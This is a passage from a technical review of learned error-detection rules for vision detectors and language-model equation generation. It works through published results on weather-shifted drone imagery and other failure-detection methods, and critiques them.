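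Shakarian and colleagues also suggest using a rule's confidence to estimate how much shift a condition can withstand. If confidence stays near 0.75, the condition remains error detecting until the model is wrong about more than 75% of its outputs of that class. The estimate works only if confidence holds steady, and in the tank example it falls from 0.70 to 0.10.

### Single detectors in mixed weather

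Ngu, Taparia and colleagues built the MDS-A dataset to study such changes (*Multiple Distribution Shift*, 2025). They used the open-source simulator AirSim to photograph a simulated city from a drone looking straight down, and labelled each object as a pedestrian, a vehicle, nature or construction. Of the six training sets of 1,000 images each, one has no weather effects and each of the others has one dominant effect: rain, snow, fog, dust or maple leaves. Three test sets, also of 1,000 images each, mix several effects. The city, the camera angle and the classes stay the same, so any drop in performance is mostly due to the weather.

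Each of the six object detectors was trained on a different training set. On new images with the same weather as in training, their F1 scores were between 0.67 and 0.73. On the hardest mixed set, F1 fell to 0.15 for the detector trained without weather and to 0.31 or 0.32 for the others.

Ngu and colleagues then ran DetRuleLearn on each detector's own training data, with a recall budget of ε = 0.5, and applied the resulting rules to the mixed sets. This is the most direct test of whether learned rules still work when the data distribution shifts.

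| Detector | Test set | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weather | 1 | 0.35 → 0.62 | 0.27 → 0.25 | 0.31 → 0.36 |
| No weather | 2 | 0.16 → 0.54 | 0.14 → 0.13 | 0.15 → 0.21 |
| No weather | 3 | 0.50 → 0.65 | 0.35 → 0.30 | 0.41 → 0.41 |
| Snow | 1 | 0.59 → 0.61 | 0.55 → 0.50 | 0.57 → 0.55 |
| Snow | 2 | 0.44 → 0.47 | 0.26 → 0.25 | 0.32 → 0.32 |
| Snow | 3 | 0.63 → 0.65 | 0.52 → 0.49 | 0.57 → 0.56 |
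| Dust | 1 | 0.59 → 0.61 | 0.54 → 0.49 | 0.57 → 0.54 |
| Dust | 2 | 0.43 → 0.46 | 0.25 → 0.24 | 0.32 → 0.32 |
| Dust | 3 | 0.58 → 0.60 | 0.47 → 0.43 | 0.52 → 0.50 |
| Maple leaves, rain, fog | 1, 2 and 3 | no change | no change | no change |

The rules clearly still worked on the detector trained without weather effects. If the scores pool all objects, the rules discarded roughly 70% of its outputs on the second test set, and more than 95% of the discarded outputs were wrong. This detector probably mistakes many leaves and snowflakes for objects, and the boxes around them may be unusual enough to trigger a rule.

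The rules for the snow and dust detectors were much weaker. On the first test set, only about 55% of their flags were right. That is above the detectors' 41% error rate, so precision rose slightly. But F1 fell from 0.57, because raising it would have required more than 71.5% of the flags to be right.

It is odd that the results for the other three detectors didn't change at all, because DetRuleLearn adds every condition that fits the budget, and a budget of 0.5 is very large. Perhaps the selected conditions almost never held on the test images. Weather can also break a rule. One of the published example conditions checks whether the colours inside a box are green. If a rule flags a "nature" label when its box isn't green, snow on the trees would make it flag correct labels.

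Recall fell by much less than the budget allowed, which Ngu and colleagues find noteworthy. In 11 of the 18 cases, however, recall started below 0.5, so it couldn't have fallen by the full 0.5.

### Choosing which detectors to trust

Discarding outputs always loses some recall, which Leiva and colleagues tried to recover by running all six detectors on the same images. They learned the rules for each detector separately, from that detector's own training data. The detectors may label the same object differently, so the method needs a way to resolve these contradictions.

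Leiva and colleagues treat this as abduction, which means reasoning from observations to an explanation. Earlier researchers used abduction to diagnose faults. Here the observations are the detectors' outputs, and the explanation is a list of model-and-class pairs to accept, such as "vehicle" from the snow detector. An object receives a label if a detector outputs that label, the list includes that pair, and no error detection rule flags the output. The best list gives the most labels while keeping the rate of contradictions at or below a limit, δ.

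Suppose an image contains one object, which the snow detector labels "vehicle" and the fog detector labels "pedestrian". No rule flags either output.

| Pairs accepted | Labels | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | 1 |
| Snow detector's "vehicle" | 1 | 0 |
| Fog detector's "pedestrian" | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Setting δ = 0 rules out accepting both pairs. Accepting either one alone gives a single label, so consistency doesn't determine which output to drop, but a learned rule can. If the supposed pedestrian's box is far larger than those in the fog detector's training data, a rule may flag that output, leaving only "vehicle".

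The disputed object's label can also depend on how many other objects each detector labels, which is a worse reason for choosing it. Suppose the fog detector labels four more objects "pedestrian", and the snow detector misses all four. Rejecting the fog detector's "pedestrian" outputs would leave one label, while rejecting the snow detector's "vehicle" outputs would leave five. The disputed object is then labelled "pedestrian", whatever it really is, because the objective rewards the number of labels and evidence about their correctness enters only through the rules.

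Leiva and colleagues solve the problem in two ways. The exact method is an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables take whole-number values. The variable A is 1 if object ω receives class c and 0 otherwise, and Con is 1 if the object receives two incompatible classes c and c′. The program maximises the number of labels within the limit on contradictions:

$$\max \sum_{\omega}\sum_{c} A_{c,\omega} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{\omega}\sum_{(c,c')} \text{Con}_{\omega,(c,c')} \;\le\; \delta \sum_{\omega}\sum_{c} A_{c,\omega}$$

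Further constraints require every label to come from at least one detector and every object to have at least one label. Rejecting a pair removes all its outputs. But the program as printed in a 2026 follow-up doesn't have to use every output of an accepted pair, so it can also drop outputs one at a time. In the example with five supposed pedestrians, it could keep the other four and label the disputed object a vehicle, which also gives five labels and so results in a tie again.

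The faster method is a heuristic search that goes through the model-and-class pairs one by one. For each pair, it filters the outputs with rules learned at several values of ε and adds the largest filtered set that keeps contradictions within the limit. Milder rules leave more outputs, so the search uses stricter rules only when milder ones would leave too many contradictions. The result also depends on the order of the pairs. In the one-object example with δ = 0, the object gets its label from whichever pair comes first.

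If an object still has several labels at the end, an optional tie-breaker keeps the one from the most confident detector.

### Results on 15 test sets

Leiva and colleagues added 12 test sets to the three in MDS-A, with different mixtures and strengths of weather. The integer program with the tie-breaker had the highest F1 on all 15. In the version in the March 2026 AAAI conference proceedings, they report average relative gains over the best single detector of about 13.6% in F1 and 16.6% in accuracy. In absolute terms, average F1 rose from 0.42 to 0.47 and average accuracy from 0.27 to 0.32. The table gives F1, and the averages are calculated from the individual results.

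| Test set | Best single detector | Majority vote | Heuristic search | Integer program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First MDS-A set | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| One very strong effect | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Hardest set | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Average of all 15 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

The heuristic search was less dependable. It beat the best single detector on eight test sets, tied on three and lost on four. On the hardest set, an F1 of 0.21 is a relative gain of 17% but still too low for most practical uses.

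The way the thresholds were chosen probably makes the new methods look better than they are. Leiva and colleagues tried 11 values of δ, from 0.01 to 1, and the same 11 values of ε. They describe no validation data for choosing among these. The values of δ they call "optimal", typically between 0.1 and 0.3, came from varying δ on the test sets. Someone using the system in a new place could not know the best values in advance. The single-detector baseline was also picked with hindsight, as the best of six on each test set, but from far fewer options.

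Some of the gains are also small enough to depend on how each study counts errors. On the third MDS-A set, the integer program scored 0.56 and the best single detector scored 0.54. Ngu and colleagues reported 0.57 for two of the detectors without rules on what appears to be the same set.

The evaluation requires information that a deployed system wouldn't have. To decide which outputs referred to the same object, Leiva and colleagues matched each detector's boxes to the true objects in the image. In real use, the system would have to match the detectors' boxes to one another, which would introduce new mistakes.

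The majority vote does surprisingly poorly, with a lower F1 than the average single detector on every test set. Its scores also don't follow the pattern of the other methods, whose accuracy equals F1/(2 − F1) to within about 0.01. On the first test set, the vote's accuracy of 0.34 would correspond to an F1 of 0.51, but its reported F1 is 0.28. Leiva and colleagues may have calculated the vote's F1 differently, in which case accuracy is the safer comparison. The integer program still has higher accuracy than the vote on 14 test sets and ties with it on the remaining one.

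### What the ablation left out

Leiva and colleagues tested the contribution of only one component, the tie-breaker, by removing it. The heuristic search's F1 fell by 10 to 17%, while the integer program's scores didn't change on any test set. They suggest this is because the program's solutions already contained almost no contradictions. That is hard to reconcile with the program's objective, which is to maximise the number of labels. A second, contradictory label for an object adds to that number, so the program should include as many contradictions as its limit allows, leaving some for the tie-breaker to resolve.

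The study did not include a run of the program without the error detection rules, so it doesn't isolate what the rules contribute. Six detectors trained in different weather will find different objects, and pooling their outputs could account for much of the gain. A useful baseline would pool all the outputs without the rules and keep the most confident label for each object.

They did vary ε before the abduction step. A larger budget raised precision, lowered recall and reduced the contradictions between detectors, as one would expect from discarding more outputs. These results show how the filter behaves, but not whether the final labels would be worse without it.

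### Conditions from embeddings

Leiva and colleagues released the follow-up in August 2026. It uses six new detectors based on vision transformers and replaces the hand-written conditions with ones computed from embeddings. For each detector and class, the method sorts the embeddings of the training detections into three clusters and records the centre of each. With four classes, each detector has 12 centres, and the method measures the distance from a new detection to each one. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, computes the probability of error from these distances.

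The predictions that these conditions flagged in the mixed-weather sets were usually errors, but the conditions missed most errors. Error precision averaged 0.74 and error recall averaged 0.19. Precision was highest for the no-weather detector (0.88) and lowest for the snow detector (0.61). The no-weather detector had also benefited most from the rules in the study by Ngu and colleagues.

Leiva and colleagues write in their main text that, before combining the detectors, they used the true labels to remove every box that matched no real object. In their supplement, however, they describe keeping these boxes. If they did remove them, the test covers only classification errors, not the phantom objects that a detector may report in strange weather. They list detecting phantom objects without the true labels as future work.

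On the unaltered test sets, the new system did no better than voting. Average F1 was 0.63 for the integer program, 0.64 for both the heuristic search and a plurality vote, and 0.55 for the best single detector. The plurality vote counted only the detectors that found the object. When a missed object counted as a vote for "no detection", its F1 fell to 0.46. The poor result for voting in the earlier study may therefore be due in large part to how that study counted votes, although it also used different detectors.

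Leiva and colleagues also compared the embedding conditions with hand-written ones on the same detectors. The final F1 scores differed by less than 0.002, which they take as evidence that the method no longer needs domain knowledge. Yet the two kinds of rule flagged almost entirely different outputs. Of the 8,673 detections flagged on the first MDS-A set, both kinds flagged 405 (4.7%), only the embedding rules flagged 3,347, and only the hand-written rules flagged 4,921.

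If two nearly separate sets of flags lead to the same score, the score may depend little on the flags. On the hardest test set, F1 was 0.342 with the embedding rules and 0.329 with only the flags that both kinds of rule agreed on. If the overlap is as small there as on the first MDS-A set, keeping only the shared flags removes most of them, so most of the filtering raised F1 by only about 0.01.

A second dataset, DroneVehicle, comes even closer to testing the rules alone. It contains real aerial photographs of vehicles, some in colour and some in infrared, and Leiva and colleagues trained one detector on each kind. The two detectors almost never gave the same object different classes, so the abduction step had almost nothing to resolve. Any difference between the integer program and the plurality vote must therefore come mainly from the rules. With the integer program, precision rose from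 0.785 to 0.792, recall fell from 0.588 to 0.584, and F1 stayed at 0.672. The infrared detector alone had a slightly higher F1 of 0.680.

### An attack on the vote

The follow-up's main positive result comes from a simulated attack on the weather detectors. The attacker targets each object with probability p, picking three of the six detectors at random and making all three output the same wrong class. A plurality vote is vulnerable because the other three detectors may disagree with each other or miss the object. The table shows average F1 over the 15 test sets.

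| Probability of attack | Best single detector | Plurality vote | Heuristic search | Integer program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| 0.3 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.42 |

Both systems use the tie-breaker here. At p = 0.9, the integer program's F1 is about 22% higher than the vote's in relative terms. The program's score has lost a third of its original value by then, though Leiva and colleagues write that it has "barely moved". The program is more robust but slower, taking 264 to 349 seconds for each unattacked test set, compared with 2 to 20 seconds for the heuristic search.

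On DroneVehicle, where the attacker controls one of the two detectors for each attacked object, the advantage was smaller. At p = 0.9, F1 was 0.395 for the integer program, 0.410 for the heuristic search and 0.376 for the plurality vote.

Leiva and colleagues credit the robustness mainly to consistency between detectors. But as the example with one object shows, consistency alone gives the program no basis for choosing the outputs of detectors that were not attacked. The rules could provide one, because the attack, as described, changes the class that a detector outputs and apparently leaves the embedding unchanged. A pedestrian relabelled as a vehicle would still have an embedding close to the pedestrian centres, and a rule could flag the mismatch. For DroneVehicle, Leiva and colleagues say that the filter flags the altered detections.

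An attacker who altered the image itself would probably change the embeddings too, which could remove much of this advantage. The study doesn't test such an attack, and it again includes no run without the rules. Two more runs on the same attacked outputs would separate the explanations. One would use the integer program without any rules, and the other would take a plurality vote on the outputs that the rules leave unflagged.

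## Other methods that detect or describe model failures

Most classifiers give each class a probability, so the simplest error detector flags an output when its class probability falls below a threshold, as in Chow's rule. This probability is often called the model's confidence, which is a different measure from the confidence of a rule. Thresholding needs no conditions, auxiliary models or rule learner, so a learned rule should at least beat it. When Kricheli and colleagues tested their rules on images, they did not compare them with a threshold but with a neural error detector, which may be easier to beat.

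Qiu and Miikkulainen (2022), in *Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model*, tested a detector of that kind, Introspection-Net, on three networks that classify small photographs. They measured average precision, which summarises error precision over all thresholds. Introspection-Net scored lower than the plain class probability on all three networks, with 42.1% against 47.1% on one of them.

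### Scores that learn from past errors

Qiu and Miikkulainen's own detector, RED, uses the base model's record to adjust the class probability. Each training example gets a target of 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong, and the residual is this target minus the class probability. A Gaussian process then learns to predict the residuals. This is a statistical model that estimates a value for a new point from the values at similar points, together with a variance that is high when no similar points exist. RED judges similarity by both the input and the full list of class probabilities. With p for the class probability and r̂ for the predicted residual, the score of a new output is

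$$\text{score}(x) = p(x) + \hat{r}(x)$$

Suppose the GPS classifier outputs "bus" with a probability of 0.95. If the classifier was usually wrong on similar tracks, the predicted residual might be −0.50, which lowers the score to 0.45. If no training track was similar, the predicted residual is close to zero and the score stays near 0.95, but the variance is high. A scooter trip could produce this high variance, which might flag the trip even if no one had written a condition for scooters.

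On 125 mostly small public datasets, RED had the best average rank of eight detectors (1.39, against 2.93 for the plain class probability). It was significantly better than the class probability on 87 of the 122 datasets where Qiu and Miikkulainen compared the two, and significantly worse on none. On the three image networks, average precision rose modestly, from 47.1% to 49.9%, from 48.8% to 52.5% and from 71.8% to 73.4%. The variance also helped pick out unfamiliar inputs. When Qiu and Miikkulainen mixed photographs of house numbers into the test images of a network trained on animals and vehicles, average precision for finding those photographs was 86.3% with the variance and 83.0% with the class probability.

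Like EDR, RED can't learn from a model that makes no mistakes on the labelled examples. It also outputs only a pair of numbers, so an operator who sees a score of 0.45 knows to check the trip but not what to check.

### Rules over neuron activations

Another approach looks for reasons inside the network. In *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019), a rule specifies which neurons in a layer are on (output above zero) and which are off. If σ is such a pattern, F the network and P a property of its output, the rule has the form

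$$\forall x:\ \sigma(x) \Rightarrow P(F(x))$$

A tiny example network takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂. One neuron is on when x₁ − x₂ is positive, and another is on when x₁ + x₂ is positive. Whenever the first neuron is on and the second is off, the network outputs class 1.

For larger networks, Gopinath and colleagues run many inputs through the network, record the on/off states in one layer and train a decision tree to predict the output from them. Each path that ends in examples with the same output becomes a rule. A solver can then try to prove that the rule holds for all inputs. In a network that gives collision-avoidance advice to drones, one rule covered 109,417 of 384,221 inputs, and the solver proved a narrower version of it within five minutes.

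Such a proof covers only what the network outputs. For example, it could establish that the network labels every image with a certain pattern "5", but not that every such image shows a 5. Predicting errors requires labelled examples, as in EDR.

Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, adapted the method to this purpose by training a decision tree for each layer to predict whether the network was right. They combined the trees' predictions by vote and returned "uncertain" after a tie. They compared this detector, Prophecy, with SelfChecker and DeepInfer. SelfChecker raises an alarm when the activations in most of a chosen set of layers resemble those of training examples from a different class than the one the network outputs. DeepInfer works backwards through the network's weights to derive conditions on the inputs.

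Prophecy was the only one of the three that could handle both images and tables of data without changes. DeepInfer generally did best, but its results were still poor. When Pinconschi and colleagues reran its original tests, DeepInfer flagged between 50 and 152 of 200 outputs from each of nine credit-risk models, although each model had made only 2 errors. It flagged nothing for a house-price model that was wrong 147 times out of 292. SelfChecker did much better in a rerun on an image network, catching 1,251 of 1,955 errors with 239 false alarms, for an error F1 of 0.73.

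Pinconschi and colleagues prefer a different measure, the Matthews correlation coefficient, because F1 changes if one counts correct outputs instead of errors as the thing to find. With TP for errors flagged, FP for correct outputs flagged, FN for errors missed and TN for correct outputs left alone, it is

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

Random flags score about 0 and perfect ones score 1. SelfChecker's counts give 0.68.

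The newest version of the activation method shows that such rules can fail badly on new data. In *Prophecy*, Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025) applied it to CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images to captions. CLIP correctly classified 98% of 5,173 pictures of cars and trucks. The researchers took the 97 errors and 400 of the correct outputs, recorded 263,168 activations for each image, and learned rules from about 350 of the images.

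The published rule for errors combines three activation thresholds. Its precision was 100% on the training images but 36% on the test images, where it caught 8% of the errors. The reported percentages fit a test set of 149 images with 49 errors, in which the rule flagged 11 images, 4 of them correctly. Eleven images picked at random would include about 3.6 errors on average, and the rule's MCC is 0.02. The published rule for correct outputs is no better, since 67.0% of the images it matched were correct, compared with 67.1% of all the test images. The test figures show none of the potential that Gopinath and colleagues see in these rules. There are over 700 times as many activations as training images, so a tree can easily find thresholds that separate the training errors by luck.

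The results were better on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. One published error rule had a test precision of 80% and a recall of 30%, similar to the embedding conditions for aerial images, whose flags were also mostly right but missed most errors.

### Ranges learned from correct data

A rule can also describe what correct data look like, so that a model's output becomes suspect when it doesn't fit. Naik, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Learn Statistical Rules Inferred from Data?*, learn such rules without using the model at all. A person lists measurable properties of the data, and their program finds the range that contains nearly all the training examples. For a property φ, the limits a and b satisfy

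$$\mathbf{P}\big(a \le \phi(x) \le b\big) = 1 - \delta$$

Naik and colleagues set δ to 0.02, so each range covers 98% of the examples. In one set of street scenes, the range for the aspect ratio of a car's box is 0.07 to 2.77. For rules that combine two properties, the program sorts the objects of a class into four groups by one property, such as size, and finds a range for the other property in each group. Six properties of the boxes gave 252 rules in total for seven classes.

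One rule for "person" relates the size of a box to its vertical position in the image. When an object detector's outputs broke this rule, they were wrong 92% of the time. In EDR's terms, breaking the rule is a condition with a confidence of 0.92. Naik and colleagues found the rule by training a linear classifier on known errors and checking which violations were most strongly associated with them. Choosing the useful ranges therefore requires a record of the model's mistakes, even though setting them doesn't. Naik and colleagues don't report how many outputs broke the rule, so its error recall is unknown.

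Flagging every object that breaks a rule would cause many false alarms. The 252 rules amount to 36 per class, and each rule excludes about 2% of correctly labelled training objects. A real pedestrian therefore breaks 0.72 rules on average. If the rules were independent, 52% of real pedestrians would break at least one. The true share is probably lower because the rules overlap a lot.

The number of violations also doesn't reliably indicate accuracy. The detector's outputs violated 7.8 rules per image on street scenes like those in its training data and 15.3 on scenes from another dataset. Yet its mean average precision, the usual score for object detectors, was higher on the second dataset (56 against 44). The second dataset may produce more violations because it has more objects per image or a different camera position, which would change the normal relation between size and position.

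Range rules can catch errors that ordinary scoring misses. In one picture, the detector drew a single "person" box around almost two people. The box overlapped one of them enough to count as correct, but it broke a rule because it was too wide for a pedestrian. However, range rules may miss an error with ordinary measurements, such as a van labelled "car".

### Failures described by a simulator

Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022), in *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events...*, start from the failures. Their method, SEDE, describes them in terms of a simulator's settings, such as the angle of a driver's head. They tested it on three networks that estimate the direction of a head or locate points on a face, which a car could use to detect a drowsy driver. The method has four steps:

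1. Group the real images on which the network fails, according to which neurons contributed most to its outputs.
2. For each group, search the simulator's settings for varied images that produce similar neuron activity.
3. Find similar simulated images on which the network fails and, for each of these, a nearly identical one on which it succeeds.
4. Learn rules over the settings that separate the failures from the successes.

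A typical rule predicts an error when the head turns more than 50.34 degrees to one side. To check the rules, Fahmy and colleagues generated 500 new images for each group, using settings within the ranges given by that group's rules. One of the networks was right on 87.0% of random simulated images, but its accuracy on the groups ranged from 6.2% for the worst to 79.8% for the best. For 25 of the 26 groups that had rules, accuracy was significantly lower than on random images.

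Another five groups of failures got no rules. In one of them, the cause may have been jewellery, which the simulator cannot draw. EDR has the same limitation when nobody supplies the right candidate condition.

Engineers can use the rules to generate training images of the difficult cases. With 50 extra images per group, accuracy on real images rose by 4.5, 6.1 and 18.7 percentage points for the three networks. The third network's accuracy rose from 51.0% to 69.7%, but only to 55.6% when the extra images were random. Fahmy and colleagues apparently measured these gains on the same real images whose failures guided the method, so the improvement on new images may be smaller.

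SEDE's rules could flag an output at run time only if another system first measured the head's angle, because a real photograph doesn't come with a record of it.

### Requirements and outputs

All the methods in the table need some labelled examples, if only to choose a threshold. The second column lists what else they need.

| Method | Also needs | Output | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|---|
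| EDR | Candidate conditions | A flag and the condition that held | Check the condition, or remove it from the rule |
| Probability threshold | Class probabilities | A score | Review low-scoring outputs |
| RED | Inputs and class probabilities | A score and its variance | Review low scores and unfamiliar inputs |
| Activation rules | Access to the neurons | "Correct", "incorrect" or "uncertain" | Review the output |
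| Range rules | Measurable properties | The range that an output breaks | Check that property |
| SEDE | Access to the neurons and a simulator | Settings under which the network fails | Add training data, or restrict use |

Pinconschi and colleagues didn't include EDR in their comparison, and RED predates EDR. The methods' published scores aren't comparable because they come from base models with different error rates. A fair test would give EDR, RED and a probability threshold the same base model and labelled examples, then compare how many errors each catches at the same number of false alarms.

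These methods can be combined. "The class probability is below 0.6" and "the box is too large for its position" are both valid EDR conditions, and the learner could choose between them. A rule learned this way would also show how much the hand-written conditions add to the probability alone.

### Whether people can use the rules

Rules have an obvious advantage over scores if people understand them, but these studies offer little evidence that people do. Fahmy and colleagues chose rule learning because they consider rules easy to interpret. None of their five research questions tests whether engineers find the cause of a failure faster or more reliably with the rules than by looking at the images.

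The 2019 study by Gopinath and colleagues came closest to testing rules with people. They translated some of the neuron patterns in the drone network into ranges of distance, angle and speed, and showed the results to experts on the system. The experts confirmed that one rule was valid and new to them. It stated that at a certain distance and certain angles, the speeds of the two aircraft made no difference to the advice "clear of conflict". Experts can evidently judge a rule about physical quantities, but this one described the network's normal behaviour rather than its mistakes, and the study didn't measure whether it helped anyone make a better decision.

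Long rules are harder to read, but how much harder depends on how they join their conditions. EDR joins them with "or", so one true condition is enough to explain a particular flag, even if the rule has 40. Someone who wants to know everything the rule rejects must still read all 40, and may find that many overlap.

Activation rules join their conditions with "and", so no single condition explains the result. One of the digit rules in *Prophecy* sets 12 thresholds, such as 888.6 and 2,202.6, on the outputs of 10 neurons. The rule had a precision of 100% and a recall of 78% on test images of the digit 5. But a reader can't tell what any of the thresholds means, and a shorter rule of this kind would be no clearer.

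SEDE's rules have familiar conditions but form an ordered list, in which each rule applies only if no earlier rule did. In the published example, the first rule predicts an error when the head turns more than 50.34 degrees, and the fourth predicts a correct output when the head tilts by 60 degrees or less. An engineer who read only the fourth rule would wrongly conclude that the network handles any upright head, even one turned more than 50.34 degrees.

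### Conditions that go with errors without causing them

Repairing a model requires addressing the cause of its errors, while a flag only has to coincide with them. In an invented example, a model classifies vehicles in photographs from a new camera and an old one, which takes blurred pictures and happens to be in a snowy region.

| | Old camera | New camera | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 40 of 80 wrong | 2 of 20 wrong | 42 of 100 wrong |
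| No snow | 10 of 20 wrong | 8 of 80 wrong | 18 of 100 wrong |

The error rate is 42% with snow and 30% overall, so "there is snow" is a valid error detecting condition. But snow makes no difference for a given camera. The old camera has an error rate of 50% and the new one 10%, with or without snow. Training the model on more snowy pictures would not address the problem. If someone replaced the old camera, the error rate with snow would fall to 10%, and the rule would mostly flag correct outputs.

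Some conditions are symptoms of an error and can't be its cause, such as a second network's disagreement or a contradiction between two labels. Removing the second network would remove the warning without fixing the error.

Naik and colleagues argue that their 98% requirement filters out many accidental patterns. Dogs often appear outdoors in photographs, for example, but in fewer than 98% of cases, so their program wouldn't learn that dogs must be outdoors. However, the requirement filters out only weak patterns. If a fixed camera took all the training pictures, the relation between a pedestrian's size and position could hold in 98% of them and change when someone moved the camera.

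SEDE's search favours varied images. Fahmy and colleagues note that a search could otherwise produce only blue-eyed faces turned by 45 degrees, although eye colour doesn't affect the network. SEDE also pairs each failure with a nearly identical success. If a blue-eyed face turned slightly less gives a correct output, the rule learner can use the angle, but not eye colour, to separate the failure from the success.

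Their check with 500 new images is also stronger evidence of a cause than a count of past errors. They chose the settings at random within the rule's ranges, so a hidden factor like the old camera couldn't determine which images had which settings. The drop in accuracy shows that the combination of settings causes failures in simulated images, but not that every setting in the rule matters. A rule that required both a turned head and blue eyes would pass the same check even if eye colour had no effect. To test eye colour, an engineer would have to change it and nothing else in the image.

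## Language models that turn word problems into equations

Each error detection rule described so far names a class from a fixed list, but a language model generates text rather than choosing from such a list. Yang and colleagues adapted the rules to the equations a language model generates for school word problems. To their knowledge, they were the first to apply such rules to language-model output.

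Equations suit the method because a program can count their parts and try to solve them. EDCIM (Error Detection and Correction for Interpretable Mathematics) also handles flagged equations in a new way, sending them to a stronger language model with a written description of the suspected fault instead of discarding them or replacing them using a fixed rule.

### Two earlier studies

EDCIM's conditions come from two studies by Shakarian's group. *An Independent Evaluation of ChatGPT on Mathematical Word Problems (MWP)* tested ChatGPT in early 2023 on DRAW-1K, a set of 1,000 algebra problems. ChatGPT failed on 84% of them when told to give only the final numbers and on 20% when it could show its work. In one problem, one number is three times another, and adding 20 to the smaller gives 6 more than the larger. ChatGPT wrote the right equations but made an algebra mistake and answered 42 and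 14 instead of 21 and 7. A solver program doesn't make that kind of mistake, which is a good reason for the language model to write only the equations.

The study also trained models to predict the failures from the number of equations, unknowns and operations in each problem. When the language model showed its work, the best predictor had an error precision of 0.78 and an error recall of 0.69, for an F1 of 0.73. These scores fit the data only if partly correct answers counted as wrong, which makes 49% of the answers wrong. Flagging every answer would then give an F1 of 0.66. The predictors also took their counts from the dataset's correct equations, which aren't available in real use. EDCIM instead counts the operations in the equations the language model wrote.

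Ngu, Lee and Shakarian (2023), in *Diversity Measures*, needed no correct equations. They put the same question to GPT-3.5 many times and measured how much the answers varied. If P(e) is the share of answers that contain the number e, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{e} P(e)\,\log P(e)$$

If ten answers to the problem above are all "21 and 7", the entropy is 0. If three of the ten are "42 and 14" instead, it is about 1.22, using natural logarithms. A similar measure, Gini impurity, is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares. For ten identical answers, it is 0 if the problem asks for one number but 1 − 2 = −1 if it asks for two, so a threshold on it would partly sort problems by how many numbers they ask for.

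On DRAW-1K, entropy explained about 97% of the variation in failure rates, but each point in that fit covered at least 100 problems. Predicting failure on a single problem was much harder. A neural network that used the diversity measures had an error precision of 0.41 and an error recall of 0.69. Those scores imply that about 19% of the answers were wrong, so its flags were right roughly twice as often as random ones.

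Variety can also mislead. Where failure was common, one of the measures sometimes fell as failures rose, and Ngu and colleagues suggest that varied answers may include a lucky guess. The opposite case, in which a model repeats the same wrong answer, is probably more important for EDCIM. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) separated errors that a model repeated in all 15 extra samples from errors that varied. They scored detectors by the chance of ranking a random error as more suspicious than a random correct answer, so guessing scores 0.5. An entropy-based detector scored 0.82 to 0.92 on the varying errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on the repeated ones. Larger models made fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones.

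Those questions covered science and trivia, not mathematics, but a test that looks for varied answers would also miss the error if a model always read "6 more than" as "6 times". A different model might not make the same mistake. Of the questions on which one model repeated an error, a larger model from another company repeated the same error on only 9.6%. This favours conditions built from a second model's answers, like those in the metal price study, but EDCIM uses its second model only for revision.

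### One problem from start to finish

The run below is invented, but its steps and quoted feedback follow Yang and colleagues. The small model is Phi-3 Mini, which anyone can run on their own hardware, and the stronger one is GPT-4o, for which OpenAI charges per call.

1. Phi-3 reads the problem about the two numbers, along with seven worked examples, and writes three equations: larger = 3 × smaller, smaller + 20 = larger + 6, and larger − smaller = 6. The third is a misreading.
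2. A program called SymPy tries to solve the equations and finds no solution, because the first two give 21 and 7, which differ by 14. A learned rule also fires because its condition is "the number of equations is 3 or 4".
3. Templates turn these findings into sentences: "The system is unsolvable" and "The system contains too many equations", followed by the advice to reduce their number.
4. GPT-4o receives the problem, Phi-3's equations, these sentences and one example of a corrected system. It drops the third equation.
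5. SymPy solves the remaining two and returns 21 and 7.

If no rule fires and the equations have a solution, Phi-3's version goes directly to the solver. The study counts every unsolvable system as wrong, so a flag from the solvability check is always right. The study accepts a system with several solutions if one of them is the true answer.

The check can't detect a wrong system that has a solution. If Phi-3 had written "smaller + 20 = 6 × larger", SymPy would have returned 20/17 and 60/17. A learned rule might still flag this system because it contains two multiplications or because Phi-3's other answers differ. A condition that the answer isn't a whole number would also flag it, but none of the candidate conditions cover the size or type of the answer.

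### Choosing the intervals

To measure diversity, EDCIM has Phi-3 answer each problem ten times. The diversity conditions use entropy, Gini impurity and the distance of the answers from their largest common core. The other conditions describe the complexity of the equations: how many there are, how many operations they contain, and how deep their parse trees are. A parse tree shows how an expression nests, so 3 × (x + 2) has a deeper tree than 3 × x.

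Each measure yields many candidates with different intervals, such as "4 or 5 equations" and "8 or 9 equations". Training selects the intervals associated with errors, but people write the feedback in advance. They write one description and one suggestion for low values of each measure, and another pair for high values. Some of this advice is hard to act on. For example, when Phi-3's answers are too uniform, the suggestion is to encourage more variation, but GPT-4o writes only one revision.

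The learner is DetRuleLearn from the GPS study with two changes. First, the rule no longer mentions a class:

$$\text{error}(X) \leftarrow \text{cond}_1(X) \vee \text{cond}_2(X) \vee \dots \vee \text{cond}_k(X)$$

Second, the budget ε now applies to the total number of training problems, N, instead of the number of true members of a class. With 100 training problems and ε = 0.1, the rules may flag up to 10 correct answers. Since EDCIM discards nothing, the budget now limits how many calls to GPT-4o go to answers that were already right, instead of protecting recall.

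The printed algorithm defines the number of false alarms as N minus the errors caught. Under that definition, a condition that caught 5 errors in 100 problems and flagged no correct answers would count as having 95 false alarms, and the budget would exclude it. The original algorithm by Xi and colleagues counts only the correct outputs that meet the condition as false alarms, and the EDCIM experiments presumably did the same.

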